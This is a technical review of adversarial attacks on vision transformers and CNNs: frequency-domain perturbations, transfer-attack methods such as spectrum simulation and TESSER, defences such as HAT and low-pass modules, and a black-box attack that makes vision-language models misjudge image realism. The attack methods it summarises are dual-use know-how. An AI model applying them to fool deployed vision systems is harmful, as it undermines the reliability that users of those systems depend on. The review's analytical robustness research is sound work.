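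Training can have an even larger effect for attacks that replace part of the image. Bai, Mei and colleagues pasted optimised texture patches over up to 10% of each image, which left DeiT-S with 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 19.7%. Training the ResNet with CutMix, which itself pastes pieces of one image into another, raised its accuracy under this attack to 49.1%.

Some papers in this dispute use "robustness" to mean accuracy on unusual but unattacked images, such as photographs with fog or drawings without texture, so those results don't bear directly on attacks. Bai, Mei and colleagues did find a lasting advantage for transformers on such images and credited self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) attributes part of that advantage to other design features, while Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*,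 found no clear winner between transformers and recent CNNs.

### Pre-training and distillation

The frequency experiments often pair a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K with a ResNet trained on ordinary ImageNet, so the extra images may affect the comparison. Kim and colleagues tested ViT-B with and without ImageNet-21K pre-training. The version with it was more robust below 45 dB, where the extra data helped more against magnitude and phase attacks than against pixel attacks. Above 45 dB, that version was more vulnerable, particularly to the pixel attack.

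Extra training data probably doesn't explain why pre-trained ViTs were weaker than ResNets against phase attacks, because it seems to reduce that weakness. Kim and colleagues also found similar trends when they compared only models trained on ordinary ImageNet. Differences in augmentation, optimiser and training length could still explain the gap.

Shao and colleagues concluded that pre-training on clean images does not improve robustness, but their evidence comes from CNNs. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, two ResNet-type models trained with very large extra datasets scored 8.1% and 6.5%, compared with 13.2% for ResNet50-32x4d and 14.3% for ResNet18. Those datasets consisted of web photographs and differ from ImageNet-21K in much more than size. The result may not carry over to ViTs.

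Most of the other evidence on ViTs favours pre-training, but studies disagree about the distortion sizes at which it helps. In PGD tests by Benz and colleagues, pre-training lowered the attack success rate on ViT-L/16 from 77.0% to 60.1% at 0.3 grey levels but made almost no difference at one grey level. Kim and colleagues instead found a disadvantage at very small distortions. The two studies used different attacks and checkpoints, and no experiment has separated the effects of these two differences.

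Distillation from a CNN has a clearer effect on pixel attacks. Shao and colleagues tested three sizes of DeiT with and without a teacher, again at 0.001 (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | PGD, no teacher | PGD, CNN teacher | AutoAttack, no teacher | AutoAttack, CNN teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 36.8 | 40.6 | 23.4 | 31.1 |
| DeiT-S | 48.9 | 52.4 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| DeiT-B | 46.6 | 55.6 | 20.4 | 42.7 |

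Except at a perturbation limit of 0.005, training with a teacher raised accuracy in every case, and by much more under AutoAttack than under PGD, the weaker attack. At 0.005, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 4.3% under PGD with a teacher and 7.1% without one. Under AutoAttack, both models had an accuracy close to zero at that limit.

This can be consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that the pixel attack was the strongest of their three on distilled DeiT-S, while the phase attack was stronger on the version without a teacher, because they ranked attacks on one model and Shao and colleagues ranked models under one attack. Distillation may make a model harder to fool with pixel changes and even harder to fool with phase changes.

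PGD also overstated robustness less when the model had a teacher. For DeiT-B, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack fell from 26.2 points to 12.9. This fits the idea that curved feature paths make harmful perturbations hard for simple attacks to find, since a CNN teacher made the smallest DeiT's feature paths less curved. The plain ViT-B/16 fits less well, because its feature paths were also strongly curved but its gap was only 9.1 points.

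### Distortion measures and frequency

An L-infinity limit restricts the peak of a perturbation, while PSNR depends on its root-mean-square size. A pattern that alternates between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ at every pixel, the highest possible frequency, has a root-mean-square size of $\epsilon$. A low-frequency sine wave with the same peak has a root-mean-square size of only $\epsilon/\sqrt2$, which is 3 dB less distortion. If a smooth mixture of low-frequency waves has a peak four times its root-mean-square size, it has 12 dB less distortion than the alternating pattern. The attacker can't flatten the peaks without adding high frequencies. Equal L-infinity limits therefore tend to allow more squared error in high-frequency attacks, so a model that is weak at low frequencies may look robust.

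Perceptual measures can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. MS-SSIM mainly compares the pattern inside small windows of the two images. If a window contains faint texture with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, brightening all of it by 2 levels leaves its correlation with the original at 1, whereas adding independent fine noise of the same root-mean-square size lowers the correlation to about 0.71. Both changes give a PSNR of 42 dB. The full measure also compares brightness and contains constants that reduce the difference, but it still tends to penalize gradual changes across the image less. Low-frequency attacks then seem more effective for the same measured loss of quality.

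Kim and colleagues found the same trends under all four of their quality measures. But they didn't match the attacks by L-infinity distance, so Shao and colleagues' robust accuracy at a distance of 0.001 can't be compared with results for a phase attack at 45 dB.

### Recent comparisons and newer models

Later reviews have largely accepted the case for matched training. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) calls the early comparisons unfair and reports that CNNs of matched size can equal or outperform ViTs under PGD. In the experiment on DeiT-S and ResNet-50, though, the ResNet led by at most 0.06 percentage points, which is a tie. The review also says that ViTs are especially vulnerable to phase changes and that their performance drops more steeply under subtle spectral distortions. "Subtle" is misleading, because in Kim and colleagues' tests the difference between ViTs and ResNets under phase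 attacks disappeared at the smallest distortions.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites 2022 work that found that transformers had no general advantage under standard training, and a 2024 regularisation method that made ViTs more robust than CNNs. It describes these comparisons as largely empirical and lacking any analysis of what attention does during adversarial training.

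Much recent work has moved to DINOv2, a family of ViTs that learn general-purpose image features without labels. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) found DINOv2 extremely vulnerable to attacks that distort its features without targeting a particular task. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that the small version performs well under blur and JPEG compression, which mainly remove high frequencies, but that plain PGD ruins its performance.

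Larger models aren't reliably more robust either. Kim and colleagues found that they were more robust under all their attacks. But in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which uses DINOv2 to spot defects in product images, larger versions of the model did worse under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack results, the small ViT scored highest, the large one slightly lower and the base one lowest.

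These DINOv2 results don't separate low frequencies from high ones or magnitude from phase, so they don't show whether the model shares the weaknesses of older ViTs. A ranking by AutoAttack accuracy, such as RobustBench's, can't show this either, because all four attacks in AutoAttack perturb pixels under a pixel-based limit.

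## Frequency methods for attacks that transfer between models

Transfer attacks are another way to test whether ViTs and CNNs respond to the same parts of an image. If a perturbation computed on one model (the source) also fools another (the target), the two probably share some of the features it disturbs.

Linear models make this more precise. Suppose the source scores the correct label by $w\cdot x$ and the target by $v\cdot x$. With an L2 limit of $\epsilon$, the most damaging perturbation for the source is $-\epsilon w/\|w\|$, and it lowers the target's score by

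$$\epsilon\,\|v\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$. The cosine is 1 if both models weight the pixels in the same proportions and 0 if their weights have nothing in common. It is also a sum of contributions from each frequency band, and a band that either model ignores contributes nothing. If ViTs and CNNs are weak at different frequencies, attacks should therefore transfer poorly between them.

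The damage also depends on $\|v\|$, the target's overall sensitivity. Swapping source and target leaves the cosine unchanged, so in this simple model, attacks that transfer better in one direction must do so because the target in that direction is more sensitive.

### Transfer between ViTs and CNNs

Benz and colleagues computed attacks with seven steps of I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random start. They limited the perturbation to 16 grey levels, more than 50 times the 0.3 levels at which their white-box attack fooled most models. The table gives the percentage of images that each target model misclassified, with the last row showing the percentage without an attack.

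| Attack computed on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 100 | 84.7 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 33.9 | 25.3 | 40.8 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 18.2 | 14.7 | 100 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 80.6 | 100 |
| No attack | 9.3 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 7.0 |

Benz and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between models of the same family and poorly between families. Across all the pairs they tested, including ResNets with extra training data, attacks from CNNs had success rates of 13.5% to 18.2% on ViTs, and attacks from ViTs had success rates of 20.5% to 40.9% on CNNs. The researchers conclude that models of the same family learn similar features.

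These rates again include mistakes the models make without an attack. Assuming those mistakes remain under attack, attacks from CNNs added only 3 to 9 percentage points to the ViTs' error rates, while attacks from ViTs added 17 to 25 points to the CNNs' error rates. The asymmetry is therefore larger than in the raw figures, and a perturbation of 16 grey levels computed on a ResNet causes almost no additional errors in ViT-L/16.

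Shao and colleagues found the same asymmetry with FGSM, which they chose because single-step attacks often transfer better than multi-step attacks. To explain it, they suggest that high-frequency patterns are specific to the model that learned them. ViTs respond less to these patterns, so an attack on a ViT has to rely on something more general and should transfer better. They offer this explanation as an assumption and don't test it.

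The results for MLP-Mixer count against this explanation. In Shao and colleagues' filtering experiment, a Mixer was almost as sensitive to high-frequency perturbations as the CNNs were. By their reasoning, attacks on a Mixer should transfer about as badly as attacks on a CNN. But in the table, attacks on the Mixer fooled the ResNets as often as attacks on ViT-B/16 did, to within 0.3 points. How often a ResNet fails seems to depend mostly on the ResNet, as the linear model would predict if ResNets are easier to disturb.

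Attacks on one ResNet fooled the other more than 80% of the time, so high-frequency patterns also can't be specific to a single model, though they could be specific to a family of models.

*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) includes baseline results for attacks made on four transformers and tested on four CNNs. With MI-FGSM, which adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step, attacks made on ViT-B/16 transferred worst, succeeding 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 40.8% for Visformer-S, a transformer that uses convolutions in its early layers. Shao and colleagues' explanation predicts the reverse, because plain ViTs resisted high frequencies best. Resemblance to the target may matter more, although CaiT-S/24, which has no such convolutional layers, had the highest average success rate, at 43.7%.

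A proper test would take perturbations from a ViT and a CNN with the same training, split each into frequency bands, rescale all the bands to the same PSNR and try them on new models. If Shao and colleagues are right, the low band should transfer better whichever model it came from, and the two sources should differ little within the same band. The test also needs a control for models that are fragile to noise in general. One could randomise the phases of the perturbation but keep the magnitude of every frequency, which destroys the pattern and preserves the spectrum, so any remaining damage is what noise with the same spectrum would cause.

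### Varying the spectrum of the input

Most methods for improving transfer are designed to keep the attack from overfitting the source model, that is, from exploiting quirks that no other model has. A common one computes the gradient on many altered copies of the image and averages the results. Suppose each gradient consists of a part that other models share, with length 1, and a part that changes at random from copy to copy, with length 3. The cosine between a single gradient and the shared part is about 0.32. Averaging 20 copies divides the random part by $\sqrt{20}$, which raises the cosine to 0.83. Averaging does not remove quirks that are the same in every copy, so the alterations must change them.

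Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, alter the copies by changing their spectra. Their Spectrum Simulation Attack replaces the image $x$ with

$$\mathcal T(x)=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x+\xi)\odot M\big),$$

where $\xi$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 16 grey levels and every entry of $M$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. Each DCT coefficient becomes up to 50% stronger or weaker. In the row (10, 12, 10, 12), leaving out the noise, a factor of 0.9 on the mean and 1.5 on the other coefficients gives (8.4, 11.4, 8.4, 11.4). The row is darker and has more contrast, but the stripes stay where they were. The attack averages the gradients of 20 such copies at each of ten steps.

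Changing an image's spectrum at random is meant to imitate a change of model, since models differ in which frequencies they respond to. Long and colleagues measured this difference by mapping the gradient of the loss with respect to the DCT coefficients, and found clearly different maps for different CNNs. They also prove that the transformation changes the map, but almost any alteration of the image would do that, and the proof doesn't show that the new map resembles another model's.

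The attack works well on CNNs. With Inception-v3 as the source, its average success rate on the five other ordinary CNNs was 83.9%, compared with 45.4% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, while this attack computes 20. VT-MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because it samples 20 points around the image at each step, and it reached 67.5%. Across all four sources, Long and colleagues report average gains of 6.3 to 12.2 points over three strong baselines, but these averages include results on the source model itself. The experiments did not use ViTs as sources or targets.

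Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, vary only the fine detail, and take it from other photographs. The "hard" version of their method keeps the low frequencies $F_l$ of the image and replaces the high frequencies with those of a random image $x'$ from another class:

$$\mathrm{HMFI}(x)=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(F_l(x)+F_h(x')\big)+\xi.$$

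The "soft" version blends the two sets of high frequencies in random proportions. Each step averages 15 gradients, from three other images and five brightness scales. Qian and colleagues reason that networks learn to associate fine detail with particular labels, that an attack on the original image overfits to this association, and that detail from other classes breaks it.

Qian and colleagues again used CNNs as sources, but their targets included four transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. When transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, MI-FGSM succeeded 40.3% of the time, the hard version of their attack 80.7% and the soft version 82.4%. Both versions beat Admix, an earlier attack that blends in whole images from other classes, on the transformers. They also changed the labels that Google Cloud Vision, a closed commercial service, returned for sample images.

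These figures aren't enough to rank the two methods, because the studies report different success rates even for the same baseline, source and target. Long and colleagues report 46.9%, and Qian and colleagues 40.3%. The studies may also calculate the rate differently, since Qian and colleagues divide the number of images that fool the target by the number that fool the source.

"High frequency" also has a narrow meaning here. The circle separating the two bands has a radius of 100 cycles in a 299-pixel image, so the method swaps only waves shorter than about three pixels. The added noise is a much larger disturbance, with a standard deviation of 32 grey levels, which alone gives a PSNR of about 18 dB. Independent noise in each pixel has the same expected energy at every frequency, so only about 35% of it falls inside the circle. Qian and colleagues nevertheless introduce the noise as a substitute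 for low-frequency content from the other image, on the grounds that Gaussian noise has most of its energy near the centre of the spectrum.

### Smoothing attacks computed on transformers

TESSER starts from ViTs instead of CNNs. It changes how the gradient flows back through the transformer and blurs the attacked image at every step:

$$x_{\text{blur}}=\mathcal G_\sigma(x+\delta),$$

where $\mathcal G_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur. The model receives the blurred image, so the gradient passes back through the same blur and loses some of its high frequencies. Guesmi and Shafique expect smoother perturbations to transfer better because, like Shao and colleagues, they regard high-frequency patterns as specific to the source model.

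The blur is very mild, covering three by three pixels with $\sigma=0.5$, which gives weights of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11 in each direction. It leaves the finest horizontal stripes with about 57% of their amplitude and a wave with 10 cycles across the image with 99%. Each attack step also uses only the sign of the gradient, which reintroduces sharp jumps. The finished perturbations therefore still had 45% to 47% of their measured spectrum at high frequencies, against 53% to 56% for the earlier attack ATT (Adaptive Token Tuning). Guesmi and Shafique computed these shares from the logarithm of the magnitudes, which makes differences between bands look smaller than they are.

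The other main part of TESSER has nothing to do with image frequencies. It multiplies the gradient of each token by

$$s_i=\gamma+\lambda(1-\hat\alpha_i),$$

where $\hat\alpha_i$ is the length of the token's vector, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The purpose is to concentrate the attack on important tokens, for which a long vector serves as a sign. As printed, though, the formula gives the largest factor to the shortest tokens whenever $\lambda$ is positive. Either the formula contains a slip or $\lambda$ has to be negative. TESSER also weakens gradients in some parts of the network and cuts off those that pass through attention in the deepest layers, as ATT does.

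Guesmi and Shafique attacked ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S with a limit of 16/255. Averaged over the four sources, and leaving out each source's result on itself, the success rates in their tables are:

| Targets | ATT | TESSER |
|---|---|---|
| Other transformers | 80.4% | 85.0% |
| Four ordinary CNNs | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| Three adversarially trained CNNs | 43.8% | 53.6% |

TESSER's gains over ATT on transformers and ordinary CNNs are 4.6 and 6.8 points, not the 7.2 and 10.9 reported in the abstract. Part of the discrepancy for transformers arises because TESSER's published averages include the 100% success on the source model, while ATT's leave it out. The largest gain, nearly 10 points, is on adversarially trained CNNs. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that such models remain vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, but TESSER's token scaling could equally explain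 the gain.

### Frequency content or more varied inputs

These methods could work because they change which frequencies the perturbation contains, or because they compute gradients on more varied inputs. The two explanations are hard to separate, since varying the inputs can itself act as a filter. Suppose an attacker averages the gradients from copies of an image shifted by −1, 0 and +1 pixels, and moves each gradient back into place. If the pattern of the gradient stays roughly where it was on the pixel grid while the image moves beneath it, a wave with $k$ cycles across $N$ pixels comes out multiplied by

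$$\tfrac13\big(1+2\cos(2\pi k/N)\big).$$

Averaging over the shifted copies multiplies low-frequency waves by a factor close to 1, waves three pixels long by zero, and the highest-frequency stripes by −1/3. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used this to replace the shifted copies with a direct blur of the gradient. Long and colleagues combined that blur with their own attack, so their results show what each adds against nine defended CNN-based systems.

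Adding the random spectrum changes to an attack that already blurred its gradient raised the average success rate by 31 to 38 points, depending on the source model. Adding the blur to an attack that already used the spectrum changes raised it by 3.7 to 5.5 points. In these tests, varying the inputs contributed far more than low-pass filtering the gradient. The blur had less room for improvement because it was added to a stronger attack, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

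The spectrum changes themselves don't favour any band. Because the DCT is an orthogonal transform, the gradient with respect to the original image is

$$\nabla_x J(\mathcal T(x))=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(M\odot\mathrm{DCT}(g)\big),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the altered image. The entries of $M$ average 1 at every frequency, so over many copies the method neither removes high frequencies nor strengthens low ones. Its success is a result about variety.

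To test whether the variety has to be in the spectrum, Long and colleagues left out the DCT and multiplied the pixels by the random numbers instead. With Inception-v3 as the source, the frequency version did 15.0 points better. The researchers conclude that frequencies capture more of the essential differences between models.

A simpler explanation is that the pixel version makes the image harder for the source model to recognise. Both versions produce the same expected squared error, because the DCT preserves sums of squares. For an image with a mean brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, the root-mean-square error is about 39 grey levels. The pixel version spreads this error over the image as grain. In the frequency version, about 80% of the squared error is a change in overall brightness, which most classifiers tolerate, and much of the rest falls on the strong low-frequency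 components. Long and colleagues remark that their transformation only modifies the colours. An image that the source model still recognises is likely to yield a more useful gradient than a grainy one it doesn't. To rule this explanation out, one would have to compare the two versions after reducing the pixel noise until the source model classified both kinds of copy equally well.

Mixed-Frequency Inputs combine the two effects. In the hard version, the high frequencies of the original image never reach the model, so the gradient with respect to them is zero. As written, the method is therefore also a low-pass attack with a cutoff at 100 cycles, at least until the sign step. The soft version halves the high frequencies of the gradient on average. Qian and colleagues removed the method's components one at a time and found that the borrowed detail helped most against ordinary models, while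 the noise helped most against adversarially trained ones. Testing whether the borrowed detail matters, or only the loss of the original detail, would require deleting the high frequencies without replacing them.

TESSER's main ablation switches the token scaling on and off in three parts of the transformer. Applying it to all three gave the best results, but this ablation doesn't test the blur. Measurements of the perturbations' spectra confirm that the blur makes them smoother, but don't show that smoothness makes them transfer.

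The evidence that frequency content itself improves transfer is therefore limited, and the clearest evidence comes from CNNs. The experiment still missing for ViTs would generate attacks from a ViT and a CNN trained the same way, using varied inputs, a low-pass filter on the gradient, both, or neither.

### Frequency perturbations of vision-language models

Vision-language models join an image encoder, often a ViT, to a language model so that they can describe images or answer questions about them. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on five such models, from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and BLIP families, using ten datasets of real and generated images. The attacker sees only the model's text output, so it searches by trial and error instead of transferring an attack from another model.

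In one task, the model rates how real an image looks on a scale from 0 to 10. Images that score below 4 count as generated, those above 6 as real, and the rest as undecided. The attack makes several versions of the image, each with a few high frequencies changed, keeps the one whose score moves furthest towards the attacker's goal, and repeats. In the other task, the model writes a caption. The attack changes middle frequencies and keeps the version whose caption differs most from the original caption, as measured by CLIP, a model that can compare the meanings of texts.

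Vice and colleagues report that changes to images too small to see caused models to label generated images as real and real images as generated, and made captions shorter and less informative. They infer that the models' reasoning depends more on low-level image structure than on meaning.

That inference is too strong for the realism scores. Image generators can leave traces in the high frequencies, and dedicated detectors look for them there, so a model that uses the same cue isn't necessarily ignoring the content of the picture. Also, if a model's score varies by a point after any small change, a search that picks the highest of several scores in every round will push the score upwards whichever frequencies the attacker alters. Such variation is plausible, since random noise alone often changed the answers of the model that Wani and colleagues attacked.

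Vice and colleagues ran tests across the two tasks and say the results support using high frequencies for realism and middle frequencies for captions. This suggests that the band matters to some extent, but it doesn't show that the weakness comes from the ViT. The attack uses only the finished text, which the language model influences as much as the image encoder does. Running the same search on the encoder's output alone, and on a CNN encoder for comparison, would separate the encoder's influence from the language model's.

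## Training and model design guided by frequency

Training could increase ViTs' use of high frequencies if they use them too little. If attacks do most of their damage in one band, a designer could instead make the model rely less on that band or remove it from the image. These two aims seem to conflict when that band is high-frequency.

### HAT: perturbing high frequencies during training

Bai and colleagues pursued the first aim with HAT, which perturbs the high frequencies of the training images. Its first version minimises the average of

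$$L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\alpha L\big(\theta,x+\mathcal M_h(\delta),y\big)+\beta L_{kl}\big(\theta,x+\mathcal M_h(\delta),x\big)\Big]$$

over the training set. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the bracket, $\mathcal M_h$ is a high-pass filter, and $L_{kl}$ measures how far the perturbation moves the model's predicted probabilities. Bai and colleagues set $\alpha=3$, $\beta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=2/255$. Because the filter is inside the maximisation, the search is a band-constrained attack.

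The final version drops the filter and perturbs all frequencies. Bai and colleagues considered the filter unnecessary because they had found that adversarial perturbations are more concentrated at high frequencies than photographs are.

For each batch, the default version of HAT makes three passes through the model. The first uses the clean images. Before each of the other two, HAT uses the gradients from the previous pass to move every pixel one grey level in the direction that raises the loss. It then sums the parameter gradients from all three passes and updates the model once. Training runs this way for 200 epochs, then on clean images alone for the last 100, because attacked images differ systematically from the clean ones used for testing.

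The results for ViT-B on ordinary, unattacked ImageNet images were:

| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.0% |
| Low-frequency perturbations | 81.9% |
| High-frequency perturbations | 83.0% |
| Unrestricted perturbations (HAT) | 83.2% |

High-frequency perturbations also improved accuracy on high-pass filtered images, as Bai and colleagues had intended. But both bands were very narrow. With their filter size of 10, and assuming square filters, the low band ends at 5 cycles across the image and the high band starts at 108, close to the maximum of 112. Only the unrestricted version perturbed the frequencies in between, and its 0.2-point lead over the high-frequency version could be due to chance.

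HAT takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Bai and colleagues therefore also trained ViT-B normally for 690 epochs, which takes about as much computation as HAT, and reached 82.4%. HAT still scored 0.8 points higher, a gain that longer training can't explain. ResNet-50 gained only 0.4 points from HAT, which fits the idea that CNNs already use high frequencies well.

All these figures are accuracies on clean images. Bai and colleagues do not report accuracy under any adversarial attack. They use "robustness" to mean performance on unusual images. ViT-B's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 30.6% on a set of especially hard photographs and from 36.1% to 38.5% on sketches. The HAT model was also less sensitive to single waves of fixed strength, but these waves were not chosen to fool it. HAT might provide some protection against attacks, or the final 100 epochs on clean images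 might remove most of it.

### High-frequency features with and without attacks in training

Shao and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that learning high-frequency patterns raises the clean accuracy of hybrid models but makes them easier to attack.

Both claims can hold, because Shao and colleagues compared models trained without attacks, while HAT perturbs the patterns during training. Suppose two fine patterns distinguish cats from dogs. The first has a value of +5 grey levels in a picture of a cat and −5 in a picture of a dog, and the second has values of +1 and −1. An attacker who can change each by 2 levels can turn the cat's +5 into +3, which still indicates a cat, and its +1 into −1, which indicates a dog. Training on clean images rewards the model for using both patterns, since both predict the label. Training on perturbed images penalises it for relying on the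 weak pattern but lets it keep the strong one.

A ViT could therefore learn more high-frequency features through HAT without becoming as fragile as the hybrids. One could test this by running an attack restricted to the high band on ViT-B with and without HAT, and on a hybrid, all at equal PSNR. The result might depend on when training stops, because the weak pattern becomes useful again in the last 100 epochs.

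### The spectra of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training for robustness usually lasts for the whole of training and uses larger perturbations. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet-28-10 this way on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD, and repeated their low-pass tests. As the filter widened, accuracy on attacked images levelled off at the robust accuracy, whereas in ordinary CNNs it had fallen to zero. However, the accuracy gap between clean and attacked images now appeared at low and middle frequencies, so by this measure the robust CNNs resembled ordinary ViTs.

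Chen and colleagues also averaged the magnitude spectra of 1,000 images before and after an attack and mapped

$$\log\frac{|F_{\text{adv}}(u,v)|}{|F_{\text{nat}}(u,v)|},$$

where $F_{\text{adv}}$ and $F_{\text{nat}}$ belong to the attacked and natural images. In the ordinary model, the increase was concentrated at high frequencies. The attack on the robust model added less there and more at low and middle frequencies.

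The ratio exaggerates high frequencies because photographs contain so little high-frequency content. Adding 10 to a magnitude of 1,000 raises the natural logarithm by 0.01, while adding 10 to a magnitude of 10 raises it by 0.69. Even a perturbation equally strong at every frequency would therefore look like a high-frequency one on this map. The shift between the two models is more reliable, since both maps are computed relative to the same natural images.

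For transformers, the closest measurement comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They passed clean ImageNet images through a low-pass filter, widened it step by step and recorded the narrowest band at which the model gave the correct label. Averaging over the $N'$ images that the model classifies correctly without a filter gives its frequency bias,

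$$f_{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i),$$

where $f_c(x_i)$ is a filter width at which image $x_i$ is still classified correctly. A lower value means that the model can manage with lower frequencies.

Adversarial training generally lowered this measure in ResNet, ViT, Swin and XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of tokens. The adversarially trained models' accuracy rose faster at narrow bandwidths and levelled off sooner. Adversarial training thus appears to make ViTs rely more on low frequencies too, even though ordinary ViTs already favour them.

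An adversarially trained model classifies fewer clean images correctly, and those it still gets right may be easy images that can be classified even after blurring. This could distort the results for ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 66.1%, but should matter less for ViT-B, whose clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.4%.

The curves also come from clean images, so they don't show at which frequencies an attacker can do the most damage. Results on the perturbations themselves are scarcer for ViTs. As mentioned earlier, PGD perturbations for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 have reduced mid-frequency content. This differs from what Chen and colleagues found for CNNs, but the datasets and image sizes also differ, so the two results don't establish a difference between architectures.

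Robust accuracy doesn't simply follow from leaning on low frequencies. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained several architectures with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same limit, on 1,000 images:

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 24 | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ViT-S | plain ViT | 21 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
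| ViT-B | plain ViT | 83 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 84 | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | windowed transformer | 84 | 76.6% | 57.3% |

ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B beat the plain ViT of the same size by about seven points. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to features that recent CNNs and transformers share, such as patch-like input, large filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Among ordinarily trained models, Swin-B also uses high frequencies better than ViT-B, so a model evidently doesn't need to be weak at high frequencies to be robust.

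*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measures the centre and width of the frequency band each network uses for recognition, and the network's sensitivity to noise in that band. Among adversarially trained networks, these properties correlated with accuracy under white-box attack. The correlation doesn't establish that the band causes the robustness, because stronger adversarial training could change both.

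### A low-pass module inside the network

If robust models rely more on low frequencies, increasing that reliance might make a model more robust. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, tried this with a module that filters feature maps instead of images. Inspired partly by the smoothing in ViTs, they wanted to give CNNs something similar.

The module takes the Fourier transform of a feature map $x$, weakens the high frequencies with a Gaussian low-pass filter and transforms back, which gives a smoothed map $\hat x$. It then returns

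$$\mathrm{FPCM}(x)=\alpha\hat x+(1-\alpha)(x-\hat x),$$

where FPCM stands for Frequency Preference Control Module. The first part contains the low frequencies and the second what the filter removed. The network learns a weight $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 for each feature channel. At $\alpha=1$ only the smoothed map remains. At $\alpha=0.5$ the smoothed parts cancel and the module returns $0.5x$, so it filters nothing.

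Bu and colleagues inserted the module at the ends of the network's stages and gradually lowered the filter's cutoff during adversarial training. In a Wide ResNet-34-10, the average learned weight on low frequencies rose from 0.69 in the first stage to 0.77 in the third, where high frequencies had about 30% as much weight.

They tested only CNNs. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images. AWP perturbs the model's parameters as well as the images during training.

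| Network and data | Training | Without module | With module |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AWP | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | AWP | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 22.4 | 25.2 |
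| ResNet-18, Imagenette | PGD | 59.3 | 60.5 |

Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. The gains are small but consistent. They don't seem to come from hiding the gradient, since an attacker with full access to the network can differentiate through the module. On CIFAR-10, the module lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by more than two points with PGD training or TRADES.

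Whether filtering causes the gains is less clear. Bu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with fixed values of $\alpha$, apparently with TRADES, since the result for the learned weights matches their TRADES figure. Under 20-step PGD, the network scored 52.5% without the module and 54.8% with learned weights. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, which only halves the feature map, it scored 53.9%. Even $\alpha=0.1$, which strongly favours high frequencies, gave 53.2%. More than half of the improvement thus appeared without any filtering, and may come from the change of scale, differences in training or chance.

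Bu and colleagues compare their module with frequency regularisation, an earlier method that filters the input images. The best version of that method scored 81.1% on clean images and 54.4% under AutoAttack, against 85.2% and 55.2% for the module with AWP. They attribute the difference in clean accuracy to filtering, which destroys detail in the input. But AWP training without the module reached 85.6% on clean images and 53.9% under AutoAttack, so most of the advantage in clean accuracy comes from AWP.

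In tests with low-pass filtered random noise, adversarial training made the CNN less sensitive to high-frequency noise, and the module reduced this sensitivity further, but neither helped much against noise at very low frequencies. A plain ViT is already relatively weak at low frequencies, so a module that increases its reliance on them could even be harmful.

### Why a low-pass filter can't stop a low-frequency attack

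Removing high frequencies from the input has a similar problem, which is easy to state exactly. Let $P$ be a filter that keeps a band of low frequencies unchanged and removes the rest, and suppose the attacker chooses a perturbation that lies entirely within the band, so that $P\delta=\delta$. Then

$$P(x+\delta)=Px+P\delta=Px+\delta.$$

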